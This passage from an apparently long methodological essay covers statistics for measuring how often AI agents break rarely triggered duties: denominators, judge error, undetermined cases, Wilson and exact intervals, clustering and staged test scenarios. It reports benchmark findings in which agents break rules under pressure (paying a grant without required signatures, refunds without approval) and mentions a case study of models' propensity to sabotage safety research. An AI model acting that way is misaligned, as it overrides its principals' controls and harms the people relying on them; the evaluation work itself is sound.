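Using the scenario to decide whether a duty applied is especially important when an early mistake makes a later duty seem irrelevant. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning written skills into programs that control the order of an agent's steps. One of its examples is a skill for handling American health data. The agent must recognise whether data include protected health information and, if they do, check that the required privacy agreement is in place before sending them to another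 company.

Suppose an agent must check before sending a patient's record, but it mistakes the record for ordinary data and sends it without checking. The evaluator should count this as a case where the duty applied and the agent broke it, because the data was in fact a patient's record. If the evaluator went by the path the agent took instead, the duty would seem never to have arisen, and the agent's mistake would excuse the violation it caused.

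To measure whether agents followed such skills, Dantanarayana and colleagues had GPT-5 draft a map of each skill's requirements and their order. Domain experts corrected the maps, which stayed the same for every run. GPT-5 then judged what share of the applicable requirements each run satisfied. Agents that received the written skill directly averaged 26% to 54%, depending on the model. With programs that Claude Opus 5 had compiled from the skills, all four models averaged 100%.

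A fixed map prevents evaluators from adding or dropping requirements after seeing a run. It doesn't fully settle which requirements applied, because GPT-5 could see the agent's actions when it made its judgements and could have repeated the agent's mistakes. This affects how to read the 100%. Dantanarayana and colleagues point out that a program can force the privacy check to come before the transmission but can't guarantee that the model recognises health information.

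### Comparing agents on the cases they share

Rewording a duty isn't always possible. The evaluator can then compare two agents on only the scenarios that triggered the duty for both.

Suppose Agent E changed the address in 40 conversations, and Agent F changed it in only ten of those. In the ten shared conversations, Agent E skipped the identity check three times and Agent F skipped it twice. Agent E skipped it only once in the other 30. Its overall violation rate was therefore lower than Agent F's (10% versus 20%), although it did slightly worse in the conversations where both agents changed the address.

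This comparison removes the difference in case mix, but the shared cases are a selected group in which even Agent F changed the address, perhaps because those customers were unusually insistent. The result doesn't show how Agent F would behave in the other 30 conversations or credit it for avoiding an unnecessary change. Ten cases is also a very small sample. If either agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next, repeating the test would produce a different set of shared conversations.

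For most purposes, the evaluator should publish both rates with their counts. The rate per address change matters more than the rate per conversation if the shop plans to make such changes routine, and less if it doesn't.

### Runs that end before the decision

A scenario-based denominator has its own weakness, because an agent may give up before it has a chance to break the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents office tasks that they can complete only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent must pay out a research grant, but the payment needs two signatures and has only one. Each task with a rule has a protected item, such as that payment, and a program records a violation if the item changes.

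Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models. They kept all 194 tasks in the denominator for each model and each place where the rule could appear, such as an internal document. A run in which the agent never reaches the protected item therefore counts as having no violation.

This made one model look better. When the rule was in a document and nothing urged the agents to keep going, gpt-oss-20b broke it in 59.8% of runs, the fifth-highest rate of the twelve models. But in about 37 of its 194 runs (19.1%), it used none of the work tools, so it had no real opportunity to change the protected item. Excluding such runs for every model raises gpt-oss-20b's violation rate to about 74%, the highest of the twelve, ahead of gpt-oss-120b at about 69%.

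Lee and colleagues warn that some of gpt-oss-20b's runs without violations reflect a failure to do the task. They could tell because they also wrote a version of every task with no rule, where the circumstances permitted the same action. In that version, gpt-oss-20b took the action in only 63.9% of runs, while GLM 5.3 took it in 94.3%. Because GLM 5.3 nearly always acted when it was allowed to, its 0.5% violation rate on the document rule is good evidence of restraint. Other evaluators who keep every scenario in the denominator would benefit from using the same control.

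Early stops also make the benchmark's main result harder to interpret. When Lee and colleagues told agents to finish the task and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped, the average violation rate for document rules rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. Some of the increase could have come from agents that would otherwise have quit before reaching the decision.

A model judge read 358 runs from tasks where an agent broke the rule under pressure but not without it. In 88% of the runs that stopped without pressure, the agent gave the rule or the missing approval as a reason, so most of those agents had understood the problem before they stopped. But because the sample covers only tasks where the agent's behaviour changed, it can't be used to estimate a conditional rate for the whole benchmark.

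### How well judges recognise a triggering case

Even when a duty's condition is a plain fact of the scenario, somebody has to recognise it in the record. Tan and colleagues tested how reliably people and a language model can do this for single instructions from reusable skills. Two people independently labelled 359 pairs, each consisting of one constraint and one run, and the model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, labelled the same pairs:

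| Question | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between judge and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Did the condition arise? | 352 of 359 (98%) | 318 of 359 (89%) |
| Not covered, pass or fail? | 343 of 359 (96%) | 294 of 359 (82%) |

The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 65 pairs. Of these differences, 41 were about whether the constraint applied and 24 were about whether the agent had followed it. An evaluator who checks only the judge's pass and fail verdicts would miss the larger source of error.

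All 359 pairs came from runs by one agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, which completed more tasks than the other four. The judge might do worse on the records of less capable agents, where it is often harder to tell what the agent was trying to do.

People find it much harder to agree about a whole policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two people judged whether an agent had complied with a company's policy in 120 customer-service runs. They agreed on 65% of the runs at first, and on 74% after they met to settle the criteria and labelled the runs again. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31 in the second round, because both people had become more likely to answer "compliant". The two people in Tan and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.96 on whether a condition arose. The studies used different material, but the gap is a good reason to ask about one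 duty at a time.

The low agreement also helps explain why none of the study's four automated evaluators scored higher than answering "compliant" every time. That fixed answer scored 0.688, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.591 to 0.776, is too wide to show that it was better than the evaluators.

With the policy to read, a more capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with people even less, at 0.460. It caught all 11 forbidden database changes that people had confirmed, but it also gave a failing grade to 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged entirely correct.

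When a duty rarely applies, a judge's overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring how well it recognises triggering cases, because it can score well by always giving the more common answer. A judge that labelled all 1,000 of the refund agent's runs "not triggered" would be right 98.8% of the time but would find none of the 12 large requests. Evaluators should instead report what share of the true triggering cases the judge found and what share of the other runs it wrongly labelled "triggered".

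### Why rare duties magnify errors

Suppose a judge finds 90% of the large refund requests and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. In the shop's suite, it would produce these counts on average:

- True triggering cases found: 90% of 12, or 10.8.
- Other runs wrongly flagged: 5% of 988, or 49.4.
- Cases labelled as triggered: about 60.

More than four in five of these "triggering cases" involved no large refund. If the judge counts the duty as kept in those cases, and the agent violates it in 25% of the cases that did involve a large refund, the reported violation rate is 2.7 divided by 60.2, or 4.5%.

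The general formula uses the trigger rate *q* and the conditional violation rate *v*. Let *s* be the share of true triggering cases that the judge finds and *f* the share of other runs that it wrongly flags. If it finds kept and violated cases equally often, and counts every false one as kept:

Reported rate = *v* × *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The fraction is the share of flagged cases that are real. It falls quickly as the duty becomes rarer, even though the judge stays the same:

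| True triggering cases in 1,000 runs | Cases flagged | Share of flagged cases that are real | Reported violation rate (true rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 95% | 23.7% |
| 100 | 135 | 67% | 16.7% |
| 12 | 60 | 18% | 4.5% |

Wrongly flagged runs can also raise the reported violation rate. The agent is allowed to pay refunds below $500 without approval, so a judge that mistakes a $300 request for a large one will probably record a violation. If every wrongly flagged run counted as a violation, the reported rate would be 87%. The same agent and the same rate of wrongly flagged runs can therefore produce almost any figure between 4.5% and 87%, depending on how the judge scores those runs.

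A judge may wrongly flag more than 5% of untriggered runs. The agreement figures from Tan and colleagues imply that the condition had arisen in roughly half of their 359 pairs. If the judge's 41 errors were split evenly between missed cases and false ones, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the pairs in which the condition had not arisen. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 100 of the shop's untriggered runs. The same error rate matters far less on SkillsBench, where the average constraint applies in about 40% of runs. For nine in ten flagged cases to be real at the shop's trigger rate, a judge could wrongly flag only about one in 800 untriggered runs.

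The shop can remove most false cases by having a person read the 60 flagged runs, which is much less work than reading all 1,000. Missed cases are harder to find, because the 940 unflagged runs would contain only about one. They are also more harmful if the judge tends to miss violations, for instance because an agent that ignores the duty never mentions approval. Where possible, a program should therefore identify the triggering cases from facts in the log, such as the value of the order to be refunded.

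The all-run violation rate is more accurate here because false cases that count as kept add no violations. The judge in the example would report 0.27% instead of the true 0.3%. If the judge recorded false violations, though, the all-run rate would be wrong too.

### Cases that nobody can decide

Undetermined verdicts leave a violation rate uncertain even when the duty clearly applied. Suppose the shop had lost the approval logs for 2 of its 12 large requests, leaving 3 violations, 7 kept cases and 2 undetermined ones. For *n* triggering cases with *k* known violations and *u* undetermined verdicts, the true rate for those cases must lie between two bounds:

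- Best case, if the agent kept the duty in every undetermined case: *k*/*n* = 3/12, or 25%.
- Worst case, if it broke the duty in all of them: (*k* + *u*)/*n* = 5/12, or 42%.

Dropping the two undetermined cases would give 3 in 10, or 30%. That estimate is fair only if those cases resemble the others. They may not, because the fault that lost a log may also have stopped the agent from asking for approval.

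Doubt about whether the duty applied widens the range further. If customers in four more runs asked for a refund without naming an amount, and nobody can find out what they had paid, the violation rate could be as low as 3 in 16 (19%) or as high as 9 in 16 (56%).

In their study of open-source rules, Dang and colleagues have 29 checks that return no verdict because they need evidence missing from the stored records, such as a full run of a project's tests. Suppose rules like these came up in 5,000 cases, but the checks could return a verdict in only 1,500 and found 900 violations. The violation rate would be 60% in the cases with a verdict, but could be anywhere from 18% to 88% across all 5,000. With a range that wide, the sensible next step is to record the test runs, because changing the denominator would not supply the missing evidence.

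An evaluator can also create undetermined cases by defining the outcome narrowly. Okamoto and colleagues excluded trials in which their purchasing chatbot named no supplier, which made up between 0.2% and 12.7% of trials, depending on the model. They call the resulting compliance rates upper bounds, which is correct if every excluded reply counts as a failure. But a chatbot that names no supplier hasn't recommended an uncertified one, so another evaluator could reasonably count those replies as compliant and get a higher rate than the published one.

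The compliance rate for a single combination of wording and fine can change a lot depending on how excluded trials are counted. If 15 of 25 trials were usable and the chatbot chose a certified supplier in 12 of them, the reported compliance rate would be 80%. Counting the ten excluded trials as failures would lower it to 48%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 88%.

The most compliant model would still rank above the least compliant one even if both had lost 12.7% of their trials. Its worst-case rate would be 78%, and the least compliant model's best-case rate would be 51%. But models whose published rates are only a few points apart could switch ranks.

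## What a few triggering cases can show

Even with a clear verdict on every case, the refund agent's violation rate of 25% would rest on only 12 large requests. Another 12 might have produced one violation or five. The shop's result doesn't clearly rule out a long-run violation rate of 10% or 50%. An agent with a 10% rate would break the duty at least three times in 12 cases about 11% of the time, and an agent with a 50% rate would break it three times or fewer about 7% of the time.

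### What a confidence interval claims

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range for the agent's true violation rate, which is the share of violations over an unlimited number of cases like those tested. The evaluator chooses a method of calculating the range and a confidence level, usually 95%. If the evaluator repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases from the same source, a good 95% method would produce a range containing the true rate in about 95% of the repetitions.

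The 95% is how often the method would produce a range containing the true rate if the sampling were repeated many times. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the particular range they calculated. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but only for someone who accepts the prior behind it.

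In statistics, a method's "coverage" is the share of repetitions in which its interval contains the true rate. "Interval reliability" is a safer name here because "coverage" could also mean what a duty covers.

### Where the textbook interval breaks down

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. For *k* violations in *n* triggering cases, with *v* = *k*/*n*, the 95% interval is:

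*v* ± 1.96 × √(*v*(1 − *v*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate would typically vary from one test to the next. For 3 violations in 12 cases, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.5% to 49.5%.

With 1 violation in 12, the same method would give an interval starting at −7%, which is impossible. With 0 in 12, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 12 large requests are enough to prove the agent never breaks the duty. For the two stolen-card reports, both of which the agent ignored, the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

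Tests of rare duties are especially prone to this, because they have few cases and violation rates that are often near zero. If the agent's true rate is 5% and the shop observes 12 cases, about 54% of such tests would contain no violations and produce the zero-width interval. Overall, the supposedly 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 46% of the time.

### Intervals that work with few cases

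The textbook formula fails at zero because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead considers each possible true rate and calculates the standard error that it would imply. It keeps every rate for which the observed result lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends of that range gives:

(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

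For a 95% interval *z* is 1.96, and *z*² is about 3.84. The refund agent's 3 violations in 12 cases work out as follows:

- The centre is (3 + 1.92)/(12 + 3.84), or 31.1%.
- The square root is √(2.25 + 0.96), or 1.79. Multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 15.84 gives 22.2 percentage points.
- The interval is therefore 8.9% to 53.2%.

The centre of the interval is above 25% because the formula in effect adds about four cases, half of them violations. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, describes a simpler version, the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds exactly two violations and two non-violations and then applies the textbook formula. For the refund agent, this gives 5 violations in 16 cases and an interval from 8.5% to 54.0%.

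Two other methods are common. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees an interval reliability of at least 95%, at the price of being wider than necessary in most cases. A Bayesian interval can start from a uniform prior, which treats every violation rate as equally likely before the test, and take the middle 95% of the updated distribution, Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). For four of the shop's possible results, the methods give:

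| Violations | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 24.2% | 0% to 26.5% | 0.2% to 24.7% |
| 3 of 12 | 0.5% to 49.5% | 8.9% to 53.2% | 5.5% to 57.2% | 9.1% to 53.8% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34.2% to 100% | 15.8% to 100% | 29.2% to 99.2% |
| 8 of 400 | 0.6% to 3.4% | 1.0% to 3.9% | 0.9% to 3.9% | 1.0% to 3.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tests, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it at close to their stated levels at every size.

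Drawing the true rates evenly from the whole range favors the textbook formula, because few of them are close to zero. In the earlier example of a 5% true rate and 12 cases, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate about 98% of the time, compared with 46% for the textbook interval. When Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates clustered near one end of the range, the Bayesian intervals became somewhat too wide with few cases, which is a safer mistake than being too narrow.

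Arawjo (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different design in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which presents evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods automatically. Arawjo tested candidate methods on samples of 15 to 100 items, some from artificial distributions and some drawn at random from the results of large public benchmarks. For a single yes-or-no rate, the package uses the Wilson interval.

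Both studies advise against the bootstrap, a popular method that redraws the observed cases at random thousands of times and measures how much the rate varies. If an agent has broken a duty in 0 of 12 cases, for example, every redraw contains zero violations, so the bootstrap interval has zero width too.

Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyse the refund duty, which has only 12 cases. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this cutoff. There is little danger in printing the Wilson interval as long as the shop gives the whole range, because 9% to 53% is wide enough to show how little 12 cases can establish.

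### The case for the normal approximation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defends the textbook approach. The central limit theorem applies to any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance, whether or not the scores are yes-or-no. This is an advantage for a scheme like BMMS, which counts a marginal lapse as half a violation, because the Wilson formula uses whole counts and offers no obvious way to include a half.

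Miller's method also extends to questions that come in related groups, which statisticians call clusters. The clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different runs in the same cluster, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. If runs in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In results from two popular benchmarks, Miller found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent questions.

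*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents act illegally under European Union law, uses this correction. Its 600 user requests are variations on 60 originals, and the agent tries each request ten times. The benchmark averages the ten tries, groups the 600 averages by original request, and reports both the ordinary and the clustered interval.

The two sides agree about large samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples and object to it below a few hundred. They give no exact cutoff because the number needed depends on the data. With 250 violations in 1,000 independent cases, the normal approximation gives an interval of 22.3% to 27.7% and the Wilson method gives 22.4% to 27.8%, so the choice hardly matters.

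When violations are rare, though, even thousands of cases may be too few for the textbook interval. With 3 violations in 3,000 cases, the interval again starts below zero, and with none it again has zero width. The clustered formula doesn't fix the zero width, because every score equals the average and so the terms it adds are all zero. Evaluators who expect few violations should use the Wilson interval or an exact bound, however many cases they have.

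### How much zero violations rule out

When the agent hasn't broken the duty at all, the useful question is how high its true violation rate could still be. If that rate is *v*, the chance of keeping the duty in *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *v*) to the power *n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *v* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 0 violations in 12 cases, the bound is 22%. An agent that mishandled 22% of large requests would still get through 12 of them without a violation about one time in twenty. (The Wilson interval's upper end of 24% is slightly different because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% of error on that side.)

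There is a shortcut called the rule of three, which sets the bound at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The last column below shows how many ordinary runs the shop would need on average to see that many large requests, at its trigger rate of 1.2%:

| Triggering cases, no violations | Exact bound | Rule of three | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% | 1,000 |
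| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 8,300 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 24,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 249,600 |

To show that the agent breaks the refund duty in less than 1% of cases, the shop therefore needs 299 independent large requests without a violation, which takes about 25,000 runs on average. Because the number of large requests varies by chance, 25,000 runs would produce fewer than 299 of them nearly half the time. The shop would need a little over 27,000 runs to be 95% sure of getting at least 299.

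A good agent may still fail this test. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 cases without a violation only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about a quarter of the time. The shop could decide in advance to allow one violation, but it would then need 473 cases, or about 39,000 runs, to support the same claim.

### Precision comes from triggering cases

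The other 988 conversations in the shop's suite do not narrow the interval for the conditional rate, which is 9% to 53%. They can make the results look more precise, because the Wilson interval for the all-run rate (3 in 1,000) is 0.10% to 0.88%, less than one percentage point wide. But the all-run estimate is less certain in proportion to the rate, because the upper end of its interval is more than eight times the lower end, compared with about six times for the conditional rate.

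Anglin makes the same point about programs that classify text. In one of her examples, 300 of 2,000 texts contain the feature of interest, and the program finds 264 of those 300. Recall, the share of true cases found, is 88%, with a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. The interval depends on the number of true cases, not the total number of texts. With only 30 true cases and the same recall, it would widen to 71.9% to 95.5%.

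This also applies to the judge that identifies triggering cases. If the shop checks its judge by hand and finds that it caught 11 of the 12 large requests, the observed recall is 92%, but the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 99%. The shop's violation rate would then be uncertain both because it is based on few cases and because the judge may have missed an unknown share of them.

Comparing two agents takes even more cases. Suppose the first agent mishandled three of 12 large requests and a second agent mishandled one of 12. With uniform priors and independent cases, the probability that the first agent has the higher violation rate is about 84%. Many managers would consider that too low to conclude that it does.

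When rates are small, the number of cases needed becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,679 test prompts for each model. At the shop's trigger rate, each agent would need more than 300,000 runs to receive that many large requests.

### Runs that repeat the same task

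All these calculations assume independent cases, but agent tests often break that assumption by running each task several times. Suppose the shop's 12 large requests came from four scripted customers, each used three times, and all three violations involved the same customer, perhaps one who claimed to have a manager's permission. Clustering by customer raises the standard error from 12.5 to 21.7 percentage points. If the shop treats the four customers as its cases, it has 1 violation in 4, with a Wilson interval from 5% to 70%.

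Huang's telecom data contain a larger example, the limit of one tool call per message, which the agent kept in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.66%. But they came from four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and Huang therefore uses the tasks as the independent units:

1 − 0.05^(1/114) = 2.6%

The bound is four times as high for the same perfect record. It is a cautious choice because it limits the share of tasks in which the agent would break the rule at least once in four attempts, which is at least as high as the share of single runs with a violation.

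The difference matters more for rules that rarely apply. The agent also followed the rule to look up a line's record before restoring the line in all 83 runs where it applied. If those were 83 independent cases, the upper bound would be 3.5%. But the agent attempted each task four times, so the runs could have come from as few as 21 tasks, which would raise the bound to 13%.

The truth usually lies between treating every run as independent and treating every repetition as worthless. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect:

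Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of runs in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With four runs per task, Huang's 456 runs would be equivalent to about 351 independent runs if the correlation were 0.1, and to 114 if it were 1.

An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no violations, because all the results are identical. Using the tasks as the units avoids having to guess it. Kaur also cautions against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because the correction is only approximate, and recommends a model that includes the clustering directly.

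Bowyer and colleagues tested such a model, which gives each cluster its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate that the evaluator wants to estimate. In simulations with few questions, it was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true rate as often as stated at every sample size. The textbook intervals, both ordinary and clustered, contained it too rarely. Anglin finds that formulas can also work for clustered data if the evaluator corrects both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of clusters.

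Repeating a task shows whether an agent behaves consistently on it, but it is a poor way to learn how the agent would treat other customers. If the shop ran the same 12 requests a hundred times each without a violation, a naive upper bound on the violation rate, which counts all 1,200 runs as independent, would be 0.25%. The bound would still be 22% if each request counted only once.

### Many duties at once

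The more duties a report covers, the more likely it is that at least one of its intervals misses the true rate. If the shop publishes 95% intervals for 20 duties and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 contain their true rates is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance that at least one misses, and the shop won't know which.

Readers are also likely to look first at the duties with the most extreme rates, which chance has often exaggerated. When the duties are alike, partial pooling can pull those estimates toward the average.

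The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the permitted error equally among the duties. For 20 duties and a total error of 5%, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%. The refund agent's Wilson interval would widen from 9–53% to 5–66%. With no violations, the upper bound from 12 cases would rise from 22% to 39%, and showing a rate below 1% would take 597 cases per duty instead of 299.

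This correction works even when the duties' results are related, but it may then be stricter than necessary. Arawjo makes this criticism for comparisons between agents, which usually share the same test items. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests, so evalstats uses methods that account for the shared items. Such corrections can change published conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents another statistics package, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

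A shop might also want to limit the chance that a run breaks any duty. Huang's rule for combining separate bounds is to add the upper bounds on the violation rates and add the permitted errors. For example, if each of 20 duties has an upper bound of 1% per run at 99.75% confidence, then with 95% confidence no more than 20% of runs contain a violation. The rule doesn't assume independence, but the combined guarantee is weak even though each separate bound is strong.

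If all the evidence comes from one suite, counting the runs that break any duty is more efficient. If none of 299 independent runs breaks a duty, the upper bound on the share of runs that do is 1%. But this rate is calculated over all runs, so it will be low partly because some duties never came up.

### What a clean result proves

A low upper bound and strong evidence of improvement are different things, and Kaur works out how far a result with no failures can supply the second. Her subject is red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but the calculation applies to any yes-or-no violation. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated violation rate *p* and an acceptable rate half as high. After *n* clean cases, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by:

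((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that its agent mishandles 1% of large requests or 0.5%. Twelve clean cases multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.94, so its probability falls from 50% to 48.5%. The same 12 cases would be strong evidence on a cruder question, such as whether the agent breaks the duty half the time or a quarter of the time. They would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 130.

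Kaur gives the number of clean cases needed to shift the odds tenfold. The last column converts her figures to runs at the shop's trigger rate:

| Elevated violation rate | Clean cases needed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 3.8 million |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 38 million |

From this she proves that, for any fixed maximum number of cases, a clean test within that maximum can shift the odds by the required factor if the violation rate is above a certain boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the cases. With a maximum of 100,000 cases and a required factor of only two, the boundary is about one violation in 72,000 cases.

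The proofs assume approximately independent cases and a fixed rule for deciding what counts as a violation. A stricter rule would count more violations and could move a duty above the boundary. The boundary also depends on the maximum number of cases and on how much evidence the evaluator requires, so the second result applies only to tests within those limits. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and goes back to a bound Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983.

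She also compares a clean result with a single failure. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as informative as one failure if the elevated rate is 1%, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. Below a rate of about 0.13%, one failure is more informative. Critics are therefore wrong to dismiss clean results when violations are common, though they are mostly right to do so when violations are rare.

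Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can reduce the number of cases needed. Kaur illustrates this with a team of skilled testers who would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If they fail to break a model, the odds that it is safe rise ninefold. Their whole campaign counts as one trial, even if they tried a hundred prompts, because each attempt built on the last. Measuring the real percentages would require models already known to be safe and unsafe.

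A clean result also shows only that the agent followed the duty as worded. In 181 runs where the telecom agent was required to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, it never broke the rule. In one of those runs, it checked twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold an extra gigabyte for $2. This sale complied with the rule as written, so counting violations would miss the problem no matter how many cases were tested.

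### A 0% without its denominator

Readers can't do any of these calculations if a developer publishes only a percentage. A violation rate of 0% could mean 0 in 12 cases, with an upper bound of 22%, or 0 in 2,995, with an upper bound of 0.1%. It could also be a small rate rounded down. The refund agent's rate across all runs was 0.3%, which would round to 0%, although the agent paid out a quarter of the large refunds without approval.

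In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and cases. None of the documents reported how strongly related the cases were, so readers couldn't correct for clustering. Nine documents are a small sample, and Kaur leaves the full audit to separate work.

Even an exact count can leave the rate unclear if the two use different units. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. According to the card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, a rate with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts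 could have produced 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of all responses. Users would want to know this rate because they receive individual responses.

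## Whether results from staged triggers carry over to real use

When too few cases trigger a duty, evaluators usually write more. A staged trigger is a scenario in which the duty's condition is certain to arise. For example, the shop could have a language model play 400 customers who each ask for a refund above $500. At a trigger rate of 1.2%, the shop would need about 33,000 ordinary conversations to collect that many large requests. Staging avoids the need for so many conversations, but the agent may treat staged customers differently from real ones.

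### How evaluators stage a trigger

In SIT-Eval, a method for testing AI tutors, a language model plays the student. Before each message, the software picks one of nine actions, all equally likely, and the student acts it out. The student might ask for the answer outright, which triggers the rule against solving the problem for the student. If the student completes a step correctly, the tutor must offer praise, ask a leading question and not reveal the next step.

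Some rules apply to several actions, so sampling the actions equally still tests some rules more often than others. When Mussabayev and colleagues tested their judge on 500 generated dialogues, the rule against revealing information came up 666 times and one of the rules on detecting errors only 46 times. Random actions also make the dialogues disjointed, since a student may be confused in one message and distracted in the next. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method against natural conversations.

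*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a company's written policy. A language model extracts the rules. The software keeps the five most important and lists up to 32 combinations of them for a scenario to challenge. After discarding impossible combinations, it searches a database for customers and orders that fit the scenario, then writes the customer's request and the correct response. In one scenario, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie. The policy forbids exchanges between product types, so the agent must check the customer's identity and refuse.

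Abichandani and colleagues mainly use these scenarios to improve agents, and their checks show that generated tests need human review. They ran GPT-5.4 eight times on each of 15 tasks per benchmark, and people reviewed some of the runs that the automatic grader marked successful. Only 6 of 10 airline runs and 4 of 10 runs on a device-management benchmark were correct. The others involved grading errors, missing details or mistakes in the expected responses.

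### A property of the agent or of the scenarios

Some evaluators treat staged results as evidence of a lasting tendency in the model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used simulated research tasks to measure four models' "propensity" to sabotage AI safety research. The reasoning is that a model should act the same way whether a situation arose naturally or an evaluator created it. Staging may also be the only safe option, since the alternative is to wait for real sabotage.

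Some reports limit their results to the staged scenarios they tested. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes tests of a demonstration agent that serves bank customers and must verify authorisation before it opens or changes sensitive records. The agent's violation rate was 8% on 72 generated prompts. A stricter prompt lowered the rate to 6%, and an automatic rule lowered it to zero. Microsoft says its synthetic results "illustrate the workflow, not production prevalence".

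That limit seems right for the 8%, but the comparison is still useful because all three versions faced the same prompts. A staged violation also shows that the agent can break the duty, even if customers rarely create that situation.

The overall rate depends on the mix of scenarios, and so can the ranking of two agents. SIT-Eval's results for two 2025 models, averaged over five runs, show how this can happen. The first four rows give the share of applicable rules that each tutor followed after a particular student action:

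| Student's action | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an incorrect attempt | 83% | 86% |
| Is confused about something specific | 72% | 79% |
| Completes a step correctly | 94% | 96% |
| Solves the problem | 69% | 32% |
| Equal average of all nine actions | 81% | 77% |

Claude leads when all nine actions count equally. With the same score on each action, Gemini would lead by 84% to 82% if real students' messages were 40% incorrect attempts, 30% specific confusion, 25% correct steps and 5% solved problems.

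### Reweighting staged results

If the evaluator knows the real mix, it can correct the staged rate. For each kind of trigger *j*, let *v*ⱼ be the violation rate in staged cases and *w*ⱼ the share of real triggering cases that belong to that kind. The estimated rate per real trigger is:

*v*(real) = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

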